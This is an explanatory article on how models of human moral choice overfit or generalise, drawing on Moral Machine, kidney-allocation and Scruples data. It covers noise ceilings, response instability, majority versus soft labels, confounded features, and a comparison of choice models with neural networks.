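# Overfitting and Generalisation in Models of Human Moral Choice

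## What does it mean for a model of moral choices to overfit?

Models of human moral choice predict what people will choose, or how they will judge an act, when moral considerations conflict. Researchers fit these models to moral choice data, which are records of people's choices or ratings of acts in real or described situations. Psychologists use the fitted models to learn which considerations influence people and how strongly. Computer scientists have also proposed using them in systems that must make such choices, such as a program that matches donated kidneys to patients.

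The models vary widely in size. A choice model calculates a value for each option from a few named features, such as how many people it saves and how old they are, then converts the difference in value into the probability that a person will choose each option. A neural network has many more adjustable weights and can learn combinations of features that nobody specified. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and researchers can ask it moral questions directly.

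Any model of moral choices can overfit, meaning that it fits accidental features of its training data and so makes larger errors on new data than on the training data. These features may be the particular few people who answered a question, a phrase used in the description, or the way the survey's designers paired the options.

### The prediction task

*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a model as a rule that predicts an outcome y from a description x. A loss function measures the error of each prediction against the actual outcome, and fitting the model means searching a set of permitted rules for the one with the lowest average loss on the recorded data. For moral choices, x is a case, such as two groups of pedestrians, two patients, or a paragraph about a quarrel. The outcome y may be one person's choice, a rating, or the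 share of people who gave each answer.

The choice of loss affects which forecast scores best. Suppose three in four people would save the group on the left. Forecasts of 51% and 75% both predict that a person will save that group, so they produce the same number of wrong guesses. The 75% forecast has a lower average squared error, which is the square of the gap between forecast and answer. It also has a lower average cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual answer. Under cross-entropy, a forecast of 100% gives an infinite loss the first time anyone disagrees.

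### The records

The largest record comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a self-driving car with failed brakes should do. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, the car either stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters drawn from twenty types, including a pregnant woman, a male doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog. One group may be the car's passengers. Pedestrians may have a green signal, a red signal or no signal.

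A full session has 13 dilemmas. Awad and colleagues generated two from each of six comparisons: people against pets, more lives against fewer, women against men, young against old, fit against less fit, and higher against lower social status. The thirteenth is a random mixture. Excluding the random ones, the design allows about 25.6 million distinct dilemmas, and the answers are spread very unevenly across them. Young-against-old has only 8,298 versions, so simple division gives an average of roughly 730 answers each. The status comparison has just over a million versions, with about six answers each, and the more-lives comparison has 21 million, with about 0.3 each. Within a comparison, a particular dilemma with one character on each side came up far more often than a particular dilemma with five.

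In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) asked 289 people which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking before diagnosis (one drink a month or five a day) and general health (no other major problem, or skin cancer in remission). That makes eight profiles and 28 possible pairs, and every participant judged all 28.

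With slightly richer profiles, each participant can judge only a small fraction of the possible pairs. In the second of two experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), patients differed on five features with four to six levels each. These multiply out to 2,880 profiles and about 4.1 million pairs, while the 82 participants gave at most 600 answers each. The experimenters also repeated some pairs, and participants changed their answers on the controversial ones roughly 10–18% of the time. Researchers still use pairwise choice. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study, participants worked through three pairs of kidney patients.

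*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) instead collects verdicts on 32,766 anecdotes from an internet forum where people describe something they did, or might do, and ask whether they are in the wrong. Readers vote for one of five verdicts: the writer is in the wrong, the other party is, everybody is, nobody is, or the anecdote needs more information. In one example, the writer shut the door on an insurance salesman before he could speak, and all seven voters faulted the salesman. The collection has about 627,000 votes, but the median anecdote has only eight. A model must predict the share of votes for each verdict from the text alone.

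In all these cases an error is a failure to predict what people said. None of these loss functions measures whether the people were right. Moral Machine visitors strongly favoured the young over the old, so an accurate model will reproduce that preference. Under official German guidelines from 2017, however, a car should make no distinction by age, and Awad and colleagues accept that policymakers need not follow public opinion on this point. Lourie and colleagues place their work in descriptive ethics, the study of the judgements people actually make, as opposed to prescriptive ethics.

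Some researchers want to use models of people's moral opinions to make ethical decisions. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) argue in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* that nobody has a formal statement of the true ethical principles, and that a machine could instead decide by aggregating people's opinions. A model that generalised perfectly would still reproduce whatever is wrong with those opinions.

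### Training error and held-out error

Training error is the average loss on the data used to fit the model. In a held-out test, researchers fit the model to part of the data and compute the loss on the rest. Liang specifies that this estimates performance on new data from the same distribution, which for the Moral Machine means the same website, mix of visitors and generator of dilemmas. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses cases, people or wordings from a different source, and OOD error is the loss on that test.

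Training error and held-out error can differ widely even for ordinary models. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), in *Choosing Prediction Over Explanation in Psychology*, describe a linear regression with 50 people and 20 weak predictors, each correlated 0.1 with the outcome. On average, the regression appears to explain 45% of the variance in the sample but explains only 2% in new people from the same population. With 200 people and five predictors correlated 0.4 with the outcome, the figures are 32% and 30%, so there is little overfitting.

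### A lookup table, worked through

The simplest possible model is a lookup table with one entry per dilemma. For each dilemma, it predicts that the share of people choosing an option will match the share among the n answers already collected. If the true share is p, the entry has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is its typical distance from p. At p = 0.75 the standard error is about 0.19 for five answers and 0.019 for 500.

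An error of 0.19 is worse than it may sound. With five answers, the table entry can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%, so it cannot equal the correct value. About one time in ten, the majority of the five will favour the less popular option. About one time in four, all five will agree and the entry will be 100%, so the model's cross-entropy loss will become infinite as soon as someone else disagrees.

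The overfitting appears directly in the squared error. If each answer is coded as 1 or 0, a forecaster who knew the true share, p, would have an expected squared error of p(1 − p), here 0.1875. The table does better on the training answers because each entry is the mean of the answers that produced it. With n answers per dilemma, its expected error is p(1 − p)(1 − 1/n) on those answers and p(1 − p)(1 + 1/n) on new ones. For five answers per dilemma, these errors are 0.150 and 0.225. For 500, they are 0.1871 and 0.1879, a gap too small to matter.

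When answers are sparse, the solution is to use answers to similar dilemmas as well. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, recommend methods that make assumptions about how outcomes relate at "nearby" features. If a dilemma and 19 similar ones have five answers each, averaging their entries uses 100 answers instead of five. If the true share is 75% in all twenty, the standard error falls from 0.19 to 0.043.

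But suppose the true share for the other dilemmas is 65%. The average then centres on 65.5%, and collecting more answers of the same kind will never move it to 75%. Bias is a lasting error like this one, caused by the model's assumptions. Variance is the scatter in the estimates from one sample of answers to another. *The Flatland Fallacy*, a paper on method in psychology, links bias to underfitting and variance to overfitting, and treats the noise in the problem itself as a third part of the error.

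The table below gives the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and variance, for the dilemma whose true share is 75% when its 19 neighbours have a true share of 65%.

| Prediction for the dilemma | 5 answers per dilemma | 500 answers per dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answers only | 0.194 | 0.019 |
| Plain average over all twenty dilemmas | 0.106 | 0.095 |
| Best weighting of its own answers and the neighbours' | 0.097 | 0.019 |

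Borrowing nearly halves the error when the dilemma has five answers, despite the bias, but the plain average makes the error five times as large when there are 500. The best weighting puts about a quarter of the weight on the dilemma's own answers when there are five and about 96% when there are 500. Finding that weighting requires knowing how much the dilemmas differ from one another, which in practice the researcher has to estimate from the same data.

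Choice models pool data across dilemmas on a much larger scale. They estimate one weight for "child" from every dilemma that includes a child, which assumes that a child counts for the same in all of them. Models can also pool data across people. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) does this with only eight training answers from each Moral Machine visitor.

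### Memorisation

Memorisation means storing answers to particular training cases instead of a pattern that applies to others. A lookup table only memorises. With 500 answers per dilemma, it hardly overfits by the arithmetic above, but it has no entry for a dilemma outside its training data. So a model can have one fault without the other, and a held-out test may detect only one of them.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) gives a real example from its analysis of part of the Moral Machine data. In one dilemma the car heads for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 answers, 99.4% were for killing the humans. In 44 very similar dilemmas the figure was between 11.3% and 25.5%. The paper treats the odd result as noise, and it is surely not a real moral preference. But the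 standard error for 649 answers is under 0.02, so sampling noise cannot explain it either, and something else must have affected that dilemma.

A lookup table would reproduce the bad entry. If the 649 answers were split at random, with four-fifths for training and one-fifth for testing, the table would still score almost perfectly on the test answers, because they share the same fault. A model that predicted this dilemma from the other 44 would get it "wrong" on the same split, yet it would be the better model of what people think. Holding back whole dilemmas, so that no test dilemma appears in training, removes the table's advantage.

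A model that fits its training data closely can still generalise well, though. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, discusses benign overfitting, where a model that can fit pure noise perfectly still generalises well when the data have structure. His simplest example is a polynomial with terms up to the 150th power and a penalty that grows with the power. The model is flexible enough to fit noise, but given points on a straight line, it settles on that line because it fits them with the smallest penalty. In image recognition, models that fit every training label, including labels that experimenters deliberately altered, still do reasonably well on new pictures, and their performance declines steadily as the share of altered labels grows.

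Wilson concludes that a model's parameter count is a poor measure of its complexity. Neither a network's size nor a training error of zero therefore shows whether it has overfitted moral choices. But when people split 75 to 25 on a dilemma, many answers go against the majority. A model that fits each of them exactly will generalise well only if it has a strong bias toward simple patterns, which the lookup table lacks.

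### The noise ceiling

If people split 75 to 25 on a dilemma, a model given only the dilemma can predict individual answers correctly at most 75% of the time. The noise ceiling is the best accuracy any model could reach, because people disagree with one another and answer inconsistently. Fudenberg and colleagues call the corresponding loss the irreducible error and define it relative to the features the model receives. The ceiling may rise if the model also receives the respondent's country or earlier answers.

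Researchers can't observe the ceiling directly, so they have to estimate it. A lookup table comes close to the best achievable error when each case has many answers, but when there are few, its score depends on whether it is tested on the answers used to build it or on new ones. In the running example with n = 5, the majority entry matches 78% of the answers that produced it and 70% of new ones, while the true ceiling is 75%. Agrawal and colleagues report 80.4% as an "empirical upper bound" for their Moral Machine data, and they note that they scored this table on its own training answers. The figure is therefore a safe upper bound, but it may be well above the true ceiling.

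Lourie and colleagues had a median of eight votes per story, too few for a table, so they used a statistical estimate instead. They treated each story's votes as random draws from unknown true shares and used all the stories to estimate how such shares vary. They then computed the expected score of an ideal forecaster who knows every story's true shares but not the individual votes. On the held-out stories, this forecaster's expected cross-entropy is 0.742, compared with 1.030 for their best model and 1.609 for uniform guessing among the five verdicts.

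The model thus covers two-thirds of the distance from uniform guessing to the ceiling, a ratio that Fudenberg and colleagues call completeness. But uniform guessing is an easy baseline to beat. By a rough calculation from the published vote totals, predicting the overall vote frequencies for every story would score about 1.13. Measured from that baseline, the model covers only about a quarter of the distance to the ceiling.

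### Five changes a model may face

Held-out test data comes from the same source as the training data, but outside the survey the source changes in at least five ways, often several at a time. For example, going from the Moral Machine to a kidney survey changes the people, the wording and the situation at once, so a rise in error can't be attributed to any one of them.

1. New people. Awad and colleagues found three clusters among 130 countries, with substantial differences in their moral preferences. A model trained on visitors from one cluster faces an OOD test in another, even if the dilemmas are identical.

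2. New combinations of known features. The characters and signals are familiar but the grouping is not. At 0.3 answers per dilemma, most versions of the more-lives comparison never received an answer from anyone, so a model meets this change without leaving the Moral Machine.

3. New wording, which includes new ways of putting the question. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the apparent wish to treat lives unequally came from the Moral Machine's trolley-style forced choice. If they are right, a model can predict the original answers very well and have learned the format.

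4. New kinds of situation. Here the features themselves change. A weight for "doctor" or "red signal" gives no indication of how much seven years on a transplant waiting list should count.

5. Real conduct in place of stated choice. Moral Machine visitors clicked on a picture, and the kidney studies used fictional patients. The forum stories mostly concern things that people really did, but the votes come from onlookers with nothing at stake. A model could predict every one of these answers and still be wrong about what the same people do when the cost falls on them.

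## Why do records of moral choices invite memorisation?

Records of moral choices contain many answers that no general pattern explains, and a flexible model can lower its training error by memorising them. The same person answers the same question differently on different days, and people disagree with one another even when each is consistent. Nobody answers more than a small fraction of the possible questions, and the recorded answers often fit more than one rule.

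### People contradict themselves

In the kidney experiments by Boerstler and colleagues, participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. The first experiment recruited 30 people and the second 82, and the analysis covers the 19 and 52 who gave at least 300 answers. Six pairs appeared in every session, three chosen to be easy and three to divide opinion. The experimenters shuffled the features and swapped the patients between left and right to make a pair harder to recognise.

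Response stability is the share of the time that a person gives their own most frequent answer to a repeated case. It averaged at least 99% on every easy pair in both experiments. It was 90% on the only pair in the first experiment that really divided people, and 86–88% on the three divisive pairs in the second. Stability varied a lot from person to person. Some people split their own answers almost evenly on a pair, and only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six pairs.

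Close calls explain these changes of answer better than carelessness does. The researchers fitted a choice model to each person and found that stability on the divisive pairs fell as the two patients' scores got closer (stability and the gap in scores had a correlation of 0.43). The number of differences between the patients mattered much less, and one easy pair that differed on all five features still had 99% stability. The second experiment showed little sign of carelessness. When a window asked participants to confirm each choice, they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over the answers that broke with their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one pair.

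Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger version with eight features and analysed the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants changed their answers 6–20% of the time, again mostly on the hard pairs. To learn where a person switches from favouring one patient to the other, a model needs answers to close calls, which are the least reliable in the record.

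Suppose someone has a stability of 0.86 on a particular case. The best any model can do is predict their usual answer every time, which will be right 86% of the time. If their answers on different occasions are independent, two of them will match with probability 0.86² + 0.14², or about 76%. So a model that stores one recorded answer and repeats it will score 100% on the training data but only about 76% on new answers, about ten points worse than a model that predicts the person's usual answer.

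Even the 86% is probably slightly too high, because the same answers determine both which answer is "usual" and how stable the person appears. Someone who tossed a coin each time would appear about 59% stable over twenty repeats.

Sacrificial dilemmas, which ask whether to cause one person's death to save five, produce similar reversals. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2023) gave six of them to 288 people twice, six to eight days apart, with answers on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Depending on the dilemma, 8–20% of people crossed from one side of the scale to the other, with an average of 14%. The average reversal covered 3.6 points, and just over half of the participants reversed at least once. The 14% isn't directly comparable with the kidney figures, because it counts changes between two occasions.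 By the arithmetic above, people who depart from their usual answer about 8% of the time will reverse between two occasions about 14% of the time.

Some changed answers may be real changes of mind. In the interview study *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four participants changed their view of whether a feature was relevant while they were reasoning about it. But when 241 of Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's participants returned for a third round, those who had changed a rating between the first two rounds had about three times the odds of changing it again, so the changes mostly didn't last. It is impossible to tell from a single recorded answer whether it reflects a lapse or a real change of mind, and a model that memorises the answer treats it as correct in either case.

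### Majority labels hide disagreement

Many datasets reduce several people's judgements to one label. Lourie and colleagues, for example, label each forum story with the verdict that got the most votes, although they also publish the counts.

Suppose 52% of readers think that the writer of a story was in the wrong and 48% think not. A model trained only on the majority label, "wrong", minimises its cross-entropy by pushing its probability for that label as close to 100% as it can. If it reaches 99%, it agrees with the label, but its expected loss on the next reader's vote is 2.22, about three times the 0.693 that a forecast of 50% would give. A forecast of 52% would give 0.692.

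The label also depends partly on chance. If seven readers vote on this story, a majority will choose "not wrong" 46% of the time, and even with 101 readers this will happen about a third of the time. A second story with much the same facts can therefore easily get the opposite label. The two stories have no important moral difference, so a model can fit both labels only by using an incidental feature, such as a name or the length of the post.

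Boerstler and colleagues' second experiment includes a real case like this. Patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. A was underweight and could work 20 hours a week after the transplant, while B was obese and could work 40. Participants chose A 52.9% of the time, yet average stability was 86.4%, so most people had a fairly settled view and the split was mainly between people. Two answers from different people would agree about half the time, while two from the same person would agree about 81% of the time if the answers are independent. The second figure would be 76% if everyone were equally stable, but some people were much steadier than the average. A model given only the pair can be right at most 53% of the time, but one also given each person's usual answer could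 reach 86%.

The obvious remedy is to train on the shares of votes, known as soft labels. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) supports this, arguing that persistent disagreement among experts often reflects real ambiguity, which a single vote can't represent. But soft labels based on few votes are unreliable, and a model can overfit them too. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained annotators marked the moral values expressed in tweets, but most tweets had only three or four annotators.

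Soft labels can also bring only modest gains in practice. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic comments, found that soft labels had less effect on how closely predictions matched the annotators overall than on where they matched. Models trained on soft labels ranked contested comments only slightly above unanimous ones.

A forecast of 50% is also ambiguous. It may mean that readers are likely to split evenly, or that they are likely to agree but the model can't predict which way. Lourie and colleagues separate the two by having the network predict a probability distribution over possible vote shares, which they fit to the raw counts. A narrow distribution around 50% means that an even split is likely, while a wide one means that the model is uncertain how readers will vote.

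Majority labels can also hide errors during testing. If 52% of people judge an action acceptable and 48% do not, a model that always answers "acceptable" is marked correct every time. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) instead kept the full split of judgements on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum that Lourie and colleagues used. They asked ten language models, all from 2025 or earlier, for a verdict on each dilemma many times and compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share. The models did well where people nearly all agreed. Near an even split, OpenAI's GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, and even the best models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

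### Few answers, many possible cases

The most diligent participants in the second kidney experiment judged only about one in 7,000 of the possible pairs. With so few answers per person, even a simple choice model can memorise them. For example, a model with a separate weight for each of the Moral Machine's twenty character types has 20 weights to fit to a single visitor's 13 answers. Unless some of the dilemmas are combinations of others, some set of weights will reproduce all 13 answers. This would be true even if the visitor had tossed a coin each time, so a perfect fit is no evidence about the visitor's values.

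As the number of answers grows, a simple model quickly loses the ability to fit every possible pattern. A choice model with eight weights, one for each feature in the study by Keswani and colleagues, can fit any eight answers. It can fit about half of all possible patterns of 16 answers, but fewer than one in a billion patterns of 60. A neural network with thousands of weights can still fit any pattern of 60.

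Boerstler and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from 60 answers. They fitted a separate model to each session of each participant, had it predict the choice for every possible pair of patients, and measured how often two models agreed. They used logistic regression, a simple choice model, and random forests, which combine many decision trees and are more flexible. For comparison, they simulated participants who always followed a fixed list of priorities, such as "longest wait first, then most dependents".

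| Average agreement between two fitted models | First experiment: random forest (logistic) | Second experiment: random forest (logistic) |
|---|---|---|
| Different sessions of one simulated, perfectly consistent participant | 88.3% (90.3%) | 88.6% (89.3%) |
| Different sessions of one real participant | 80.9% (84.8%) | 79.6% (82.7%) |
| Different real participants, all sessions | 75.2% (79.9%) | 73.4% (77.7%) |

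Random forest models of the same real person disagreed on about a fifth of pairs. Models of the simulated participants, who never contradicted themselves, disagreed more than half as often. That part of the disagreement comes from fitting a model to 60 answers and from any mismatch between the model and the rule behind the answers. The remaining seven to nine percentage points come from the people.

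Boerstler and colleagues take the remainder as evidence that participants changed their decision-making model between sessions. That may be right, but someone who keeps to one rule and wavers on close calls would also produce less agreement than a simulation with no lapses. The models in the last row had up to ten times as many answers to learn from, which makes them steadier, so the small gap between the last two rows may not mean that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with strangers.

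Keswani and colleagues connect this instability to prediction error. They split participants at the median by the stability of their answers and, separately, by the agreement between models of their successive sessions. Neural networks fitted to each person had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people unstable on both measures than for people stable on both. In three of the four sessions tested, error for the unstable group also tended to rise with the number of questions since training. Pure noise would keep the error constant, so some of these people's choices were probably drifting.

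### What averaging over people leaves

Individual lapses matter less when the aim is to predict a population, because they largely cancel when many people answer the same question. If 1,000 people answer once each, the standard error on the share choosing an option is at most 1.6 percentage points, however much each person wavers. Pooling answers across people also helps when each person gives only a few, though it requires its own assumptions.

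But averaging doesn't recover the share of people who prefer each option. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* for political surveys in which people choose between two profiles with randomly assigned features. When they repeated eight published studies and asked each respondent one question twice, moments apart, the two answers matched only 77% of the time on average. If a share ρ of people prefer an option and each answer flips with probability τ, the share who choose it is ρ(1 − 2τ) + τ. With ρ = 75% and τ = 14%, 68% choose the option, and a bigger sample would measure that 68% more precisely without bringing it closer to 75%.

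The right forecast for the next answer in the same survey is 68%, but that figure becomes wrong when the rate of lapses changes. Suppose 75% of people in each of two countries prefer to save the younger patient, but lapses flip 5% of answers in one country and 20% in the other. The recorded shares will be 72.5% and 65%. A model will learn a moral difference between the countries, although they differ only in how consistently people answer.

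Clayton and colleagues correct for flips with a single rate per survey because they found that the rate hardly varied with the available features. But in the kidney data, stability was 99% on easy pairs and 86% on hard ones, so a single rate would overcorrect the easy pairs. The difference may arise because the surveys contain few pairs as lopsided as the easy kidney cases, which Boerstler and colleagues selected on purpose.

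Averaging also does not remove the disagreement between people. The 52.9% for Patient A may be accurate for the group, but a decision aid for an individual doctor would need to reflect whether that doctor would choose Patient A.

### Several rules fit the same record

Averaging cannot help when two considerations always appear together. The invented record below contains four dilemmas in which a car can spare only one of two pedestrians.

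| Case | Pedestrian on the left | Pedestrian on the right | Share sparing the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Girl, crossing on green | Elderly man, crossing on red | 90% |
| 2 | Boy, crossing on green | Elderly woman, crossing on red | 90% |
| 3 | Elderly man, crossing on red | Boy, crossing on green | 10% |
| 4 | Elderly woman, crossing on red | Girl, crossing on green | 10% |
| New | Girl, crossing on red | Elderly man, crossing on green | ? |

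The rules "spare the younger person" and "spare the person obeying the signal" both predict the majority's choice in all four cases, but they predict opposite choices in the new case.

In a choice model, let a be the weight on being young and b the weight on obeying the signal. The first four cases show only that a + b = ln 9, or about 2.2, the logarithm of the 9-to-1 odds. The prediction for the new case depends on a − b. If all the weight is on age, the model predicts that 90% will spare the girl, and if it is all on the signal, 10%. A common fitting method that penalises large weights will divide the total equally and predict 50%, but that number comes from the penalty and the record contains no evidence for it. Ten million more answers to the same four cases would give a very precise estimate of a + b but no information about a − b. A held-out test wouldn't expose the problem either,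 because every child in it would also be crossing on green.

Experimenters can avoid correlated features by varying each one independently, as Boerstler et al. and Keswani et al. did for most of their pairs. That works only for the features they list. In the interview study, one participant said that the hours a patient could work shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. A model of that person's choices would give weight to work hours, and would mispredict the choice when a patient was going to live well without working. In forum stories, nobody controls which features occur together.

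*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) describes the same difficulty in turning people's choices into a written list of principles. The choices record what people decided but not why. Different language models can find different principles in the same data, and can apply the same principle differently.

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) deliberately paired values with superficial traits to see whether language models would generalise from the values or the traits. Each model read 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user's choices between two AI assistants. The preferred assistant always had both a certain value, such as avoiding harm, and a certain superficial trait, such as formal language. The test question then swapped the traits, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose the assistant with the preferred value or the one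 with the preferred trait. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, all since superseded, chose the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The number of examples made almost no difference, as one would expect when every example fits both explanations. Instructing the models to go by the value raised the figure only to 33%.

The test is a worst case, since values and superficial traits rarely coincide perfectly in real records, and the models saw the examples in a prompt without further training. The 30% result also isn't clearly a failure, because the examples support both rules equally. In one validation study, people predicted the choice that matched the user's value 91% of the time, but they had been told which value the user preferred and didn't have to infer it from the same ambiguous examples. The test therefore shows which rule these models favoured, but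 not that people would have chosen differently.

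## When does a flexible model predict moral choices better than a simple one?

A flexible model predicts moral choices better than a simple one when it has a very large number of answers to learn from and when people respond to combinations of features that the simple model omits. In the most direct comparison, on the Moral Machine data, a neural network needed about 100,000 decisions to outperform a simpler choice model, and its eventual advantage was about one percentage point. The choice model matched the network once researchers had identified the missing combinations.

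The comparison comes from two papers by one team. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) analysed 12.5 million decisions. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal and colleagues, preprint later in 2019, journal version April 2020) analysed 15.2 million. Both use only the dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians.

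### The two models

The choice model in the 2020 paper gives each group of pedestrians a value, v:

v = Σ uᵢnᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i in the group, and uᵢ is the utility, or weight, of one such character. fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. The model starts with two principles, both penalties. One applies if the car must swerve to save the group, and the other if the group is crossing illegally. With twenty character types, that makes 22 weights.

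The softmax rule then turns the two values into a probability:

P(save left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right))

The model's prediction depends only on the difference between the values. If the values are equal, the model predicts that 50% of people will save the left group. A difference of 1 in favour of the left gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded choices most probable.

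Because the weights only add up, a girl contributes the same amount regardless of who is next to her, who is across the road and what the signal shows.

The network receives the same information as 42 numbers: twenty for the characters on the left, twenty for those on the right, one for the side the car is heading towards and one for the signal. It passes them through three layers of 32 units, which gives it about 3,500 weights. A unit can respond to a combination, such as a group made up only of children who are crossing illegally, so the network can represent rules that no sum of separate weights can. But it must also learn some things that are built into the choice model, such as that a girl counts the same on the left as on the right.

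### Accuracy and sample size

In both papers, the researchers trained the models on samples of different sizes. The choice models did well with about as much data as a large laboratory experiment provides and improved little with more. The network did badly on small samples, and in the 2019 paper it began to outperform the choice models at about 100,000 decisions. More data reduces the variance of the network's many weights but can't remove the choice models' bias.

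The table shows accuracy on held-out data after training on the large datasets.

| Model | 2019 paper | 2020 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Character weights only | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Character weights and two principles | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| The same, with six types of comparison added | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| The same, after three more rounds of added features | not tried | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |

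The network also beat the 22-weight model on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models that penalises each extra weight. But with millions of answers, the penalty for 3,500 weights is tiny compared with the total loss, so the score is a weak check on complexity at this scale, and held-out error is a better guide.

How much extra flexibility helped depended on which features were added. Agrawal and colleagues also gave a choice model the two-way and three-way combinations of its features, then repeatedly removed those that made no clear difference. The final model kept 181 of the 1,562 features and was 75.8% accurate, barely above the original 75.6%. Adding six well-chosen features improved accuracy more. A feature such as "everyone on one side is old and everyone on the other is young" depends on all the characters at once, so combinations of two or three features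 can't express it.

A much bigger network has brought little improvement. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, on another subset of the Moral Machine data. It has 104,000 weights and reached 77.1%, and the largest version they tried reached 77.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with those in the table, because the test set was 1.7 million "unique" scenarios out of 5.4 million, apparently those that occur only once. Such scenarios probably come mostly from the types of comparison that allow the most variations, especially more lives against fewer.

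Goel and colleagues also found that their network could give inconsistent predictions when the two groups swapped places. They corrected this by running each dilemma in both orders and averaging the predictions. So a network can train on millions of answers and still fail to learn a symmetry that is built into a choice model.

### The lookup table's 80.4%

The lookup table's accuracy of 80.4% is 3.6 points higher than the network's, but it isn't a fair benchmark because Agrawal and colleagues tested the table on the same answers it was trained on and tested the other models on held-out dilemmas.

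Scoring the table this way helps it most on rare dilemmas. If only one person answered a dilemma, the table always matches that answer. Suppose the network's 76.8% is the best any model could achieve, and the table does no better on dilemmas with several answers. If 16% of all answers came from dilemmas that only one person answered, the table would still score 80.4%. The true share in this dataset may be different, but it appears to be about 31% in the smaller subset that Goel and colleagues used.

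The ceiling for a model given only the dilemma therefore probably lies between 76.8% and 80.4%, and the network may already be very close to it.

### What the test dilemmas cover

For the 2020 paper, Agrawal and colleagues split the data by dilemma rather than by individual answer. They sorted the dilemmas by number of respondents, divided them into groups of five, and randomly assigned one from each group to the test set. This gave roughly an 80/20 split in which memorising answers to the training dilemmas did not help a model predict answers in the test set.

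The 2019 paper states only that 80% of the dataset was used for training and the other 20% for testing. If individual answers were split this way, the most common dilemmas would have been in both parts. This overlap probably doesn't explain the paper's higher accuracies, because the model with only twenty character weights also scored higher, and it is far too small to memorise millions of dilemmas. The two papers also used different subsets of the data and coded the groups differently, since the 2019 choice model records whether a character type is present but not how many there are.

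Even a split by dilemma tests only new combinations of familiar features. The training data often includes dilemmas very similar to a test dilemma, such as one with the same characters but with the car heading for the other group. The score doesn't measure how well a model predicts a choice between one certain death and a 30% risk of two deaths, because no Moral Machine dilemma involves risk. A harder test with the same data would hold back a whole type of comparison, such as every dilemma that sets fit people against unfit people. Neither paper reports such a test.

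### Scientific regret minimisation

Agrawal and colleagues used the network mainly to find out what was missing from the choice model. The usual way to improve a model is to look at its largest residuals, the gaps between its predictions and the data, but in a large dataset many of these come from noise. Their alternative, scientific regret minimisation, compares the choice model's predictions with the network's, so that the researcher concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided.

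Suppose that f is the true share of people who would choose an option in a given dilemma, y is the recorded share and g is the choice model's prediction. If the noise in y has variance σ², the expected squared residual is:

E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ²

The researcher wants to know f − g, but the noise is mixed in with it. With more dilemmas, the most extreme noise also becomes larger, so a list of the biggest residuals increasingly consists of accidents. Replacing y with the network's prediction, h, gives:

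E[(h − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + 2E[(f − g)(h − f)] + E[(h − f)²]

The last term is the network's squared error, and the middle term depends on how the network's errors relate to the choice model's. Agrawal and colleagues argue that the network is a better guide than the data when these two terms add to less than σ². They couldn't measure this condition directly, so they assumed it held once the network predicted better than the choice model.

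The inequality isn't sufficient, however, because the method can find only those mistakes in the choice model that the network doesn't also make. If the two made exactly the same predictions, the two terms would add up to −E[(f − g)²], which is never more than σ², so the inequality would hold. But every residual would be zero, and the researcher would learn nothing from them.

One dilemma with 649 answers shows the benefit of comparing the choice model with the network instead of the raw data. In the recorded answers, 99.4% of people apparently chose to kill the humans and spare the pets. The choice model predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%, both in line with the answers to 44 similar dilemmas. This dilemma had the largest residual against the data in the first round and every later one, so a researcher using those residuals would have started by trying to explain why people prefer pets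 to a group of humans. Another dilemma with a large residual had 1,124 answers, all for the same option, although the network predicted a split of 44 to 56. Sampling noise can't explain either result, so several entries in the data are probably faulty.

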